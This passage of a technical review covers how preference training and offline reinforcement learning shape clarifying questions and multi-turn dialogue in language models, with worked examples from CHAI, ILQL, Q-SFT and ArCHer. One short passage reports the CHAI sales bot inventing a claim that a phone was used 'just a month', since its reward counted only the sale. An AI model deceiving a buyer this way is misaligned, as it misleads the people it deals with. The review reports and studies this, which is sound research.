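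Picking a reply also determines which conversation histories later comparisons come from. Workers trying to provoke harm always continued from the more harmful reply, so their conversations got worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like.

### How a clarifying question loses the comparison

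In the packing-list example, a rater who credits only what each message delivers will prefer a finished list to a question about which Georgia the user means. Anthropic's interface complicates this explanation because the rater was also the user. She would recognize a wrong guess, but her labels could still teach the model to guess.

Take the values from that example. A list for the right Georgia is worth 1, a list for the wrong one is worth 0.3, and a clarifying question is worth 0.85. Suppose every rater foresees all of this perfectly. She then prefers the right list to the question, and the question to the wrong list. If the assistant guesses the likelier meaning, which is right with probability $p$, the list wins a share $p$ of the comparisons. The reward model sees the request but not what the rater meant by it, and fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these choices gives

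$$r(\text{list}) - r(\text{question}) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The list therefore gets the higher score whenever $p$ is above 0.5, although asking is the better choice until $p$ reaches about 0.79. At $p = 0.7$, the question loses 70% of its comparisons even though it is worth 0.85 and the list is worth only 0.79 on average. This happens because a comparison records which reply won but not by how much. A right list beats the question by 0.15, while a wrong list loses by 0.55. Workers using Anthropic's interface did rate how strong each preference was, but Bai and colleagues used the ratings only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

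If real raters undervalue what a clarifying question would lead to, their labels are biased even further towards guessing. The transcripts can't be used to correct this bias, because each conversation continued only from the reply the worker picked. When the worker picked another reply over a question, nobody answered the question, so there is no data on where it would have led.

Bai and colleagues' reward model had a related weakness. On a separate evaluation set, it was confidently wrong on three comparisons in which the better reply admitted ignorance and the worse one was thorough and well written but misleading. In one case, it scored a subtly inaccurate account of American presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance. They suspect that human-written text was unfamiliar to the reward model, which was trained only on model-written replies. These errors are weak evidence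 at best about clarifying questions, since admitting ignorance isn't the same as asking a question.

### What preference training did to grounding acts

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) ran the first careful test in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. Linguists use the term "common ground" for the knowledge that two speakers share. Grounding acts are the things people say to build and check that knowledge, and Shaikh and colleagues counted three kinds. A clarification, such as "did you mean...?", is meant to prevent a misunderstanding of something already said. A follow-up question asks for more information about what was said. An acknowledgment, such as "I see", only signals understanding. If a question sounds awkward with "O.K." in front of it, it is probably a clarification rather than a follow-up.

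They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a language model the human conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the human's message and the model's. Using the same history for both made the comparison fair, but it also meant that nobody ever replied to the model.

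On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain a grounding act. In emotional support, follow-up questions made up 27.9% of the human supporters' messages and 10.8% of the model's. Clarifications made up 3.1% of the humans' messages, and the model wrote none. In the English lessons, however, the model asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did.

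How often a model asks is only part of the matter, since it may ask in the wrong places. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the model and the human both use an act or both don't, and $p_e$ is how often that would happen by chance. If two people each ask a clarifying question in 3% of their messages, and half of their questions fall in the same places, $\kappa$ is about 0.48. That is close to what Shaikh and colleagues measured between two people with counselling jobs who wrote the next message independently, although that sample included only four clarifications.

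To find out where the gap came from, they followed models through training. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on example conversations, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a synthetic set of preferences. They also tested Llama 7B models that another group had trained on human preferences with DPO or PPO. The results for emotional support were:

| Who wrote the message | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgments | Clarifications | $\kappa$ for clarifications |
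|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% | 0.48 |
| Llama 7B, untrained | 15.6% | 15.3% | 3.0% | 0.14 |
| Llama 7B, SFT | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.2% | 0.14 |
| Llama 7B, SFT and DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.1% | 0.05 |
| Llama 7B, SFT and PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.6% | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT and DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% | 0.10 |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning does not improve grounding and that preference training erodes it. The table supports these conclusions for follow-up questions in all three comparisons. Agreement with people also fell steadily for all three acts during DPO training of Mistral, but showed no such trend during supervised fine-tuning.

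The evidence on clarifying questions is much weaker. Their rate rose after PPO on Llama and after DPO on Mistral, and barely changed after DPO on Llama. Shaikh and colleagues report that PPO reduced grounding acts by 7.0% on average, but that average combines falls of 20% in follow-ups and 16% in acknowledgments with a rise of 15% in clarifications. The counts are also tiny: a hundred conversations of 22 messages contain about 1,100 supporter messages, so a change from 2.2% to 2.1% is one or two messages. By the same arithmetic, the fall in $\kappa$ for Llama corresponds to a drop from about five to two or three clarifications in the same places as the humans'.

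In the UltraFeedback training data, 13.8% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones, so a model trained on these pairs learns to associate questions with rejection. This is the most direct evidence that preference labels can discourage questions. However, the count includes every kind of question, even closing offers of more help, which may be more common in weaker responses.

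*Learning to Clarify* (2024) gives a reason for caution in interpreting a low rate of clarifying questions. It fine-tuned two related models to ask questions in conversations about tables. Zephyr 7B, which is Mistral 7B after supervised and preference training, did better than Mistral 7B on every measure, and stayed ahead after both were trained with a further method designed to teach clarification. Preference training may have changed Zephyr's habits, but it had not made clarification harder to teach.

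### Later comparisons of one model at several stages

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on newer models. They measured abstention, meaning any response that withholds a definite answer by asking for clarification, expressing uncertainty or saying "I don't know". In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. They tested the public checkpoints of Tülu 3, a Llama 3.1 base model trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

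Together, these stages made the model more likely to abstain when it should, except on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail, like the dog's weight. On those questions, abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. The last stage, with checkable answers, also reduced abstention. In a separate comparison, two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They often invented the missing detail and gave a definite final answer, even when their written reasoning had expressed uncertainty.

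Abstention is a broader measure than asking, and the small language model that identified it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Still, this result is consistent with the Llama rows in the table, where the largest fall in the clarification rate also came with supervised fine-tuning. Both results suggest that assistants ask less partly because of the example answers they learn to imitate, and not because of preference labels alone.

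### Questions in real conversations

In the 2023 experiment, the models filled in turns of conversations between people. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) instead used logs of real use from Bing Chat and WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models. It compared these logs with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant.

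The paper's abstract reports that language models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. The humans in this comparison are the models' own users, who sought clarification in 6% of their turns, while the models did so in 2%. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also sought clarification in 2% of their turns, so the models did so about as often as humans in the same role.

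Users of the language models corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% in MultiWOZ. Some of this difference comes from what the users wanted, since booking a hotel through a human assistant is a narrow task, and Shaikh and colleagues warn against direct comparisons. The language models provided more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Providing more is one way to cover several readings of a request without asking which is right. The language models also rarely asked follow-up questions, and users asked about 16 times as many.

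In WildChat, 12% of opening user turns were corrections or restatements, but after one such turn the chance of another was 30%. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, but some requests are hard throughout, and the logs aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

RIFTS is a benchmark of about 1,700 opening requests from the WildChat logs. A model trained on the logs labelled each request by predicting, from the request alone, whether the user would later have to clear something up, would ask for more, or would do neither. The assistants tested, among them GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly asked no question on 96% of the requests that needed none, but asked the appropriate kind of question on only about 2% of the rest. The predictor was only modestly better than chance across the whole dataset (0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5), so some of the requests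 labelled as needing a question may not have needed one. Still, many of those labels would have to be wrong for a 2% rate to look reasonable.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) later found much the same pattern. Models could recognise a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, yet 80% to 95% of their responses gave only an answer, so failing to notice the ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Not every model asks too few questions, though. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a baseline called Natural Behavior asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and in only 26.1% of the ambiguous ones. Its answers were no more accurate than those of a baseline that never asked.

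### Other explanations, and how to test them

Language models may lean towards answering before anyone trains them to be assistants. Shaikh and colleagues cite work by John Hewitt and others, which found that models without instruction training already tend to follow instructions, probably because their pretraining text includes so many how-to articles. Yet the Llama 7B model in the table, which had no instruction training, asked clarifying questions about as often as the human supporters. It was continuing a conversation between people that already included human questions. A single request with nothing before it may look more like the title of an article, and the emotional-support test doesn't cover that case.

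Example answers are a more likely cause of the shortage of clarifying questions. Only 11.8% of the conversations in UltraChat, the dataset used for Mistral's supervised stage, included a question from the assistant. A model that learns to imitate such data will rarely ask questions, so later reinforcement learning has few to reward. Reinforcement learning can also improve clarification. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewarded correct clarifications on unanswerable questions, and both the clarifications and the accuracy on answerable questions improved during training.

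Instructions also matter, but they mainly change how often a model asks. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask questions like a trained therapist and not to overdo it, its follow-up rate rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above the human rate, but its agreement with humans on where to ask improved only slightly. Clarifications rose from none to 1.2%, and agreement on where to use them was slightly worse than chance. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a prompted model asked too many questions on one dataset and often answered directly on another. A system prompt that demands complete answers could plausibly suppress questions. The researchers couldn't test this with the Bing Chat logs because they had no access to the system prompt.

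Users may also dislike being questioned. If so, a rater who picks the list over the question is giving accurate feedback, and training on her choice is not a mistake. Eric Horvitz warned in 1999 that badly timed interruptions annoy people. The high rate of corrections in the logs shows that wrong guesses also make work for users, but nobody in either grounding study asked them whether they would have preferred a question to a guess.

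Logs can't separate these explanations, because the model, the system prompt, the users and their requests all vary together. Comparing checkpoints of one model can narrow the cause to a stage of training, but not to a specific part of that stage, since preference training introduces new response texts along with the labels. Zhang and colleagues kept the texts fixed. They trained copies of one model on the same pairs of clarifying questions and changed only the scoring, so any difference between the copies must come from the labels. One version used a standard reward model, and the other used the outcome after a simulated user's answer. Because this part of their experiment compares questions with other questions, it tests only which one to ask. They added direct answers to the pairs in a further version to test whether to ask at all.

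The same approach would work for example answers. Researchers could train two copies of a base model on examples that differ only in how often the assistant asks clarifying questions, then give both the same preference training. To find out whether people mind being asked, researchers would have to randomly assign real users to receive either a question or a best guess, then collect ratings after the conversations finish. If the users who were asked got better results but gave lower ratings, their annoyance would be a real drawback that a reward for conversations should take into account.

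## Learning values from recorded conversations, 2022–2024

Reinforcement learning identifies which replies work through trial and error, which is slow when the trials involve people. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls such trials exceedingly tedious early in training, when the policy writes mostly nonsense. Pretrained language models start out fluent but still need many attempts. In *ArCHer* (2024), Zhou, Zanette and colleagues found that PPO needed over 100,000 samples of a simulated Twenty Questions game to average just above −17, where the worst possible score is −20.

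Live training can also do harm. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Expert Dialogue Management* (Gupta, Chow and Tulepbergenov, 2023) warns that a model may send unwanted text to the people it is learning from. Users may also teach a chatbot harmful habits, a risk that *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020) set out to avoid. Simulated users were one alternative, but in 2022 many researchers doubted that a program could imitate people well enough. Recorded conversations already existed, and training on them needed only a score for how each one went.

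The simplest way to use such scores is filtered imitation, which trains the model to copy only the most successful conversations. The model also copies the mistakes in those conversations, and it learns nothing from good replies in conversations that failed. Learning values uses all the recordings, but Jaques and colleagues found in 2019 that the network overestimates the value of replies that don't appear in them.

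Suppose a user's message has 100 possible answers, none of them in the recordings and each with a true value of 0.5. If the network's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.75. Q-learning then trains the estimates for the previous turn towards 0.75. If the errors there are just as large, the highest estimate at that turn will be about 1.0, so the overestimate grows with the length of the conversation.

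### Scoring whole replies

Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *CHAI*, reduced the damage by restricting the replies over which the maximum was taken. They trained a chatbot to sell things, using negotiations between pairs of people over 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. The reward was ten times the ratio of the sale price to the asking price, or −20 if the negotiation ended in a rejection.

They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on the transcripts. At each turn, this model drafts five replies and the program draws five prices, which makes 25 combinations. A separate network estimates the Q-value of each one, and the program picks among them at random, favouring high scores. During training, the maximum also covers only drafted replies:

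$$Q_{\text{target}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{i \le 5} Q(s', a_i), \qquad a_i \sim \text{LM}(\cdot \mid s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state after the buyer answers, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, discounts later rewards. In the example above, the best of five estimates would be too high by about 0.12 instead of 0.25. The error should be even smaller in practice because the drafts resemble recorded replies.

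Verma and colleagues tested CHAI on five simulated buyers. The fine-tuned language model alone closed 33% of its sales and earned an average of 21% of the asking price, counting failed sales as zero. The best version of CHAI, which also penalised high Q-values for unrecorded replies, closed 89% and earned 67%. An earlier system with hand-designed dialogue acts earned about as much but closed only 80%. Sixteen people who negotiated with a simpler version of CHAI rated its coherence 3.9 out of 5, against 2.7 for the language model alone.

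The reward depended only on the sale. In one sample conversation, CHAI claimed to have used a phone for "just a month", which the advertisement didn't mention. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reward encourages honesty.

### Implicit language Q-learning

CHAI can only choose among its five drafts, so if the language model rarely generates questions, the drafts will rarely include one. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) instead treated each token as an action. A network can output a Q-value for every token in the vocabulary at once, without needing drafts.

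Their method, ILQL, begins by fine-tuning GPT-2 to imitate the recorded speaker. Call the result $\pi_{\text{data}}$. A second copy of GPT-2 learns two functions: $Q(h,a)$, the value of adding token $a$ to the transcript $h$, and $V(h)$, the value of the transcript itself. Training moves each Q-value towards the reward plus the value of the next transcript $h'$:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(h,a) + \gamma V(h') - Q(h,a))^2\big]$$

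Ordinary Q-learning would put a maximum over all tokens in place of $V(h')$. ILQL avoids the maximum by training $V$ with an expectile loss:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big], \qquad u = \hat Q(h,a) - V(h)$$

The token $a$ always comes from the recordings, $\hat Q$ is a slowly updated copy of $Q$, and $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. If $\tau = 0.5$, errors in both directions count equally and $V$ settles at the average Q-value. If $\tau = 0.9$, a token whose Q-value is above $V$ counts nine times as much as one whose Q-value is below $V$ by the same amount.

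Suppose two tokens follow some transcript equally often, with Q-values of 0 and 1. At $\tau = 0.9$, the loss is smallest when $0.9(1-V) = 0.1V$, so $V = 0.9$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded token. Unrecorded tokens never enter the formula, so they can't inflate $V$. Rare tokens count for less. If the better token appears only one time in ten, $V$ is 0.5 at $\tau = 0.9$.

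Keeping two functions also separates the effect of the speaker's choices from luck in how the user replies. The loss for $Q$ is an ordinary squared error, so it averages over the different replies a user might give. Only the loss for $V$ gives more weight to better outcomes, and it compares the speaker's own choices.

To generate text, ILQL multiplies the imitation model's probability for each token by a factor that grows with the token's advantage:

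$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid h)\, e^{\lambda (Q(h,a) - V(h))}$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ acts like the inverse of the KL penalty's $\beta$, so a larger $\lambda$ lets the policy move further from the recordings. Suppose $\lambda = 8$ and a clarifying question begins with a token whose Q-value is 0.5 higher than the alternatives'. The odds of that token rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. If the imitation model would start one reply in a thousand with the question, the new policy starts about 5% of replies with it. Raising the odds helps only if the recordings contain enough questions to estimate their value. During generation, the model also uses Q-values for tokens absent from the recordings, and Snell and colleagues added another loss term to lower them.

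Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on Visual Dialogue, in which one speaker asks questions about a hidden picture and another answers. The questioner lost a point each turn until a separate program could identify the picture from the conversation. The human questioners in the recordings were already good at this, and ILQL did no better than imitation. In another version, the questioner also lost two points whenever the other speaker answered "yes" or "no", and so had to foresee the reply. With this penalty, imitation scored −10.85, filtered imitation −7.48 and ILQL −5.57.

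A simpler version with $\tau = 0.5$, which estimates how well the recorded speakers would do on average, scored −5.91. Most of the improvement therefore came from using any value function, and much less from looking for the best behaviour in the data. CHAI matched ILQL's best score but took 12.1 seconds per conversation, compared with 5.1 for ILQL, and was more sensitive to its settings. All these scores came from conversations with a simulated answerer.

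### Which methods won where

*LMRL Gym* compared such methods on eight tasks. Five are text games: a maze, a navigation game, Wordle, chess and chess endgames. The other three are conversations, in which the model plays Twenty Questions, guesses the other speaker's home city, or sells a car. Language models produced the recorded conversations. For the guessing games, GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 conversations, and smaller models trained on those produced 100,000 more. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence about how well the methods would serve people.

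In the scores below, 0 is the lowest possible reward, 50 is the average in the recordings and 100 is the maximum. All the trained models are versions of GPT-2. "Monte Carlo values" means a network trained to predict the reward each recorded conversation went on to receive. The maze scores are for the version in which the model is given its position.

| Method | Twenty Questions | Guess My City | Car Dealer | Wordle | Maze |
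|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 57.1 | 30.0 | 44.5 | 79.9 | 58.2 |
| Filtered imitation | 77.1 | 48.0 | 54.8 | 79.1 | 68.9 |
| Monte Carlo values | 87.1 | 88.0 | 57.2 | 94.9 | 75.0 |
| ILQL | 82.9 | 75.0 | 46.3 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| PPO with fresh conversations or games | 72.9 | 49.9 | 50.5 | 84.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 95.7 | 92.3 | 53.5 | 15.4 | 78.2 |

ILQL did best on the mazes and Wordle, and PPO did best on chess and endgames. Among the trained models, Monte Carlo values did best on all three conversation tasks, and on Car Dealer even filtered imitation beat ILQL. In theory ILQL should have the advantage, because it can combine a good opening from one recording with a good ending from another. Two recordings of a maze often pass through the same square, but two conversations almost never share a transcript, so combining them depends on the network treating different wordings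 as the same situation. ILQL's training targets also include the network's own estimates, while Monte Carlo targets are rewards from the recorded conversations.

GPT-4's lead in the guessing games may partly reflect the origin of the data, since the simulated speakers learned from GPT-3.5's conversations.

### Imagined conversations

Many tasks have no scored recordings. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, had GPT-3.5 invent them from a description of the task. GPT-3.5 first listed kinds of people who might take part. It then wrote a whole conversation with one of these people, under an instruction that the assistant should succeed or fail. Finally, it revised the conversation so that the person did not reveal their preferences before the assistant asked about them. Hong and colleagues trained GPT-2 on these conversations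 with ILQL.

Twelve people tried this model and a prompted GPT-3.5 as tutors and travel agents. They rated their satisfaction with the small model at 4.2 out of 5 for tutoring and 4.1 for travel, against 2.4 and 3.5 for GPT-3.5. With 50 simulated travellers, the small model's first suggestion was right 44% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Both models usually found the right activity eventually (86% and 82%), but GPT-3.5 tended to send long lists of questions or suggestions.

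These results support training on invented conversations more strongly than they support learning values from them. To compare ILQL with imitation, Hong and colleagues wrote three difficult openings for each task, such as a traveller rejecting the first suggestion, and had people rate the continuations. ILQL did much better, but the researchers had chosen situations where they expected imitation to fail, and they expected little difference in ordinary ones. The rewards are also weaker evidence than those in real recordings, because GPT-3.5 wrote each conversation to fit a predetermined outcome. The learned values therefore reflect GPT-3.5's assumptions about which replies lead to success.

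### Storing values as word probabilities

ILQL's Q and V outputs are new layers that start from random weights, although the model already has a trained output for every token. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, reused that output. Supervised fine-tuning makes each recorded token more likely. Q-SFT does so with a weight $w$ and spreads the remaining $1-w$ over all the other tokens. The fitted probability of a recorded token is then roughly

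$$p(a \mid s) \approx w(s,a)\,\pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid s), \qquad w(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{p(a' \mid s')}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a' \mid s')}$$

with rewards scaled so that no conversation can earn more than 1. If the recorded speakers use a token 20% of the time and its value is 0.5, the model learns a probability of about 0.10. Dividing by 0.20 recovers the value, and the division in the formula for $w$ does this for the next token. Hong and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, $p$ lies between $\pi_{\text{data}}Q^*$ and $Q^*$, where $Q^*$ is the Q-value under the best policy. The stored values are thus never too high.

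The final policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{data}}\,e^{\lambda p}$, where $p$ is roughly a token's value multiplied by its probability in the data. Because $p$ is not divided by $\pi_{\text{data}}$, the policy favours common tokens. A token with a value of 0.9 that appears 1% of the time has a $p$ of about 0.009, while one with a value of 0.3 that appears half the time has a $p$ of about 0.15 and gets a bigger boost. This preference would limit how much an assistant learns to ask clarifying questions if its recordings contain few of them.

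Q-SFT scored −13.1 on Twenty Questions, the only conversational task tested, compared with −13.2 for a prompted GPT-3.5, −14.2 for ILQL and −17.3 for imitation. When Hong and colleagues used only a tenth of the recordings, Q-SFT's lead over ILQL grew with larger versions of GPT-2, which suggests that Q-SFT keeps more of what the model learned in pretraining. They did not include Monte Carlo values, which had beaten ILQL on Twenty Questions in *LMRL Gym*.

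### Continuing with fresh conversations

Recordings can't show how users would respond to replies nobody tried. Offline-to-online training therefore starts from recordings and continues with conversations the current policy produces. Performance often collapses at first after this switch, because methods that guard against overrating replies can set every value too low.

Suppose the best recorded reply is worth 0.6 but cautious training has given it a Q-value of 0.1. Early in live training, the policy tries another reply, which earns 0.3. That reply now has the higher estimate, so the policy switches to it and gets worse until new conversations correct the first estimate. *Cal-QL* (2023) prevents this by keeping cautious training from pushing values below what a reference policy, such as the recorded behaviour, earned. If the reference policy earned 0.5, the 0.3 reply no longer has the higher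 estimate. On robot-control tasks, this greatly reduced the early drop in performance.

Mixing recordings into the new data is another safeguard, but in one of the *Cal-QL* tests a larger share of recordings slowed improvement. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) drops the recordings and starts with a warm-up, in which the trained policy collects new data before any updates. Performance still dipped, but it recovered faster than with *Cal-QL* when neither method kept the recordings. These tests did not involve dialogue either.

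The PPO results from *LMRL Gym* give a limited test in conversation. PPO started from the model that had imitated the recordings, then trained with the simulated speakers for up to 100,000 samples. Training was unstable, so the researchers tuned the KL penalty and kept an imitation term in the loss. Scores rose from 57 to 73 on Twenty Questions, from 30 to 50 on Guess My City and from 45 to 51 on Car Dealer. Monte Carlo values did better on all three without new conversations. Because PPO started with a policy learned from the recordings but no value function, this experiment can't show whether the *Cal-QL* remedy works for dialogue.

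### What became of these methods

By 2026, neither ILQL nor Q-SFT appears to have become a regular stage in training assistants. The evidence that they work in conversation came mostly from simulated speakers and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. In late 2024, Hong and colleagues themselves wrote that learning from recordings did not reliably beat supervised fine-tuning in dialogue.

Token-level training was also slow, because the final reward has to propagate back through every token. On one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, ILQL took more than ten days to converge, while filtered imitation took less than a day. ArCHer's offline variant kept the expectile loss but applied it to whole replies. Language models had meanwhile become good enough to simulate the user, and most later work on multi-turn training generated new conversations instead of relying on recorded ones.

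## ArCHer and hierarchical training, 2024

When each token is an action, the final reward must be propagated back through thousands of value estimates. Treating each whole reply as an action reduces this to a few estimates, but Q-learning then needs the best possible reply at every turn, and there are too many possible replies to search. CHAI's five drafts came from a language model that reinforcement learning never updated, so they did not improve.

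In February 2024, Zhou and colleagues proposed ArCHer (Actor-Critic Framework with a Hierarchical Structure), which treats both whole replies and individual tokens as actions. A critic network estimates the value of each whole reply. The policy chooses the tokens, and its reward depends on the critic's score for the finished reply.

### One decision process inside another

In the outer process, the state is the transcript, the action is a whole reply, and the user's answer produces the next state. The inner process restarts at each turn. Its state is the transcript plus the tokens written so far in the reply, its action is the next token, and it ends when the reply does. The inner process is nearly the same as single-turn RLHF, except that an estimate of how well the conversation will go replaces the reward model.

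Only the outer process needs a user, so the critic should learn as much as possible from each conversation. It does this by temporal-difference learning, which trains an estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. The critic has two parts with these losses:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\big[(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s'))^2\big]$$

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[(V(s) - \bar Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

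Here $s$ is a transcript, $a$ a reply, $r$ the reward, $s'$ the transcript after the user answers, and $\gamma$ the discount for later rewards. $D$ holds conversations from all earlier versions of the policy. These conversations remain useful because a user's answer to a reply is evidence about the user, whichever version wrote the reply. The current policy appears only in $L_V$, where it writes new replies to stored transcripts and the critic scores them, so no user has to answer them. $V$ is the average of these scores, so training the critic doesn't require finding the best possible reply.

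The bars mark target networks, copies that move a small step towards the current networks after each update. Without them, every update would also shift the values the networks are trained to match. Zhou and colleagues also trained two versions of $Q$ and $V$ and used the lower estimates to limit overestimation.

The policy then follows

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\; a \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{i} A(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a^i \mid s, a^{<i})\Big], \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

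where $a^i$ is the $i$-th token of the reply and $a^{<i}$ the tokens before it. Every token gets the same weight, the advantage of the whole reply. An optional extra network predicts that advantage from the tokens before $a^i$, and subtracting its prediction from $A(s,a)$ reduces the noise.

### A three-turn guessing game

Suppose the hidden object is an apple, a carrot, a hammer or a spoon, all equally likely. The model asks two yes-or-no questions and then names an object, earning 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Half the time, the current policy asks a question that halves the list of remaining objects. Otherwise it asks "Is it expensive?", which rules out nothing. It then names one of the remaining objects at random.

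In one game, the model asks "Can you eat it?" and hears yes, asks "Is it a fruit?" and hears no, then names the carrot. A critic that has finished learning gives these values:

| Turn | Reply | $Q$ | $V$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Can you eat it?" | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 2 | "Is it a fruit?" | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | "Carrot" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the second turn, the apple and the carrot remain. Asking about fruit guarantees a win and asking about price leaves a 50% chance, so $V$ is 0.75. This value is the target for "Can you eat it?" one turn earlier. The winning guess has no advantage because by then the policy would always name the carrot, so the credit goes to the questions.

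A critic whose estimates all start at zero learns these values in reverse order, as the reward propagates to the third turn, then the second, then the first. A token-level critic would need eleven such steps if each word and question mark is a token.

The inner process uses the advantages to change the policy's wording. On the second turn, the policy writes new replies to the stored transcript. Each token of "Is it a fruit?" gets a weight of 0.25, and each token of "Is it expensive?" gets −0.25. Over many samples, the weights on "Is it" cancel out, and the policy learns to continue with "a" instead of "expensive". With the optional network, the prediction is already 0.25 after "Is it a", which settles the choice between the two questions, so "fruit" and the question mark get no weight.

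### Learning from recordings alone

ArCHer's offline variant trains $V$ with the expectile loss of implicit Q-learning to guard against overrating replies. ILQL applies the same loss to single tokens. Advantage-weighted regression trains the policy to imitate only recorded replies, each weighted by $e^{\lambda A}$. At $\lambda = 4$, the question about fruit has 2.7 times the weight of a reply of average value, and the question about price has 0.37 times that weight.

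On Twenty Questions, where scores run from −20 to 0, this variant averaged −14.1, compared with −15.4 for filtered imitation and −16.8 for plain imitation. Replacing the expectile loss with one that estimates how well the recorded speaker would do gave −14.5. Changing the policy update to the online policy gradient had a much larger effect, lowering the score to −20.

### The experiments

Most of the experiments were online. Zhou and colleagues used Twenty Questions with a list of 157 words, an easier version with 10, and Guess My City, which has 100 cities and allows any question. They also used a murder-mystery text game and WebShop, a simulated shop where the policy must find a product matching an instruction. A small language model answered the questions in the guessing games. The policy was GPT-2, and the critic was built on RoBERTa, another small language model.

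ArCHer outperformed PPO, filtered imitation and an online version of CHAI on every task except the murder mystery, where it matched the best of them. CHAI improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. On WebShop, GPT-2 trained with ArCHer also beat GPT-3.5 with an expert-written prompt.

The researchers also tried training the critic on Monte Carlo values, the rewards that conversations went on to earn. Learning was faster at first but then became unreliable, because those rewards reflected the behavior of older policies, whereas temporal-difference targets use what the current policy would write. This is consistent with the good results for Monte Carlo values in *LMRL Gym*, where the set of recorded conversations was fixed.

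ArCHer tested its largest model, Mistral 7B, as the policy only on the 10-word game. Mistral learned much faster than GPT-2 and needed no supervised training first, but a 10-word list is an easy test for a model of that size.

### What the hundredfold gain counts

Zhou and colleagues report that ArCHer is about 100 times more sample-efficient than methods such as PPO. The figure comes from the full Twenty Questions game, where they report that ArCHer reached an average of −17 in fewer than 1,000 conversations, while PPO needed over 100,000.

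A score of −17 is a low threshold, since plain imitation reached −16.8 in the offline tests, so a ratio measured at that score is weak evidence of how the methods compare at skilled play. The figure of 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with the published settings. On this task, ArCHer collected 128 conversations per round and trained only the critic for the first 20 rounds, so it collected 2,560 conversations before the policy changed. Replacing 1,000 with 2,560 would make the gain about 40 times.

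The comparison also depends on one implementation of PPO, from *LMRL Gym*. It needed at least 1,024 new conversations for each stable update on this game and then discarded them. Filtered imitation and CHAI, which both keep old conversations, also beat PPO on the same amount of data, so much of ArCHer's gain over PPO may come from reusing data rather than from training at two levels. Token-level Q-learning on stored conversations could have separated the two effects, but Zhou and colleagues could not get it to work.

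The efficiency claim is about the number of conversations, not the amount of computing. After each round of 128 conversations, ArCHer updated the critic 50 times on batches of 256, and the policy had to generate new replies for the critic to score. This extra computing is worthwhile when people supply the conversations, but less clearly so when a simulator does. ArCHer still needed thousands of conversations, and Zhou and colleagues expect that live training with people might allow only about 100.

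### The critic's errors and its partners

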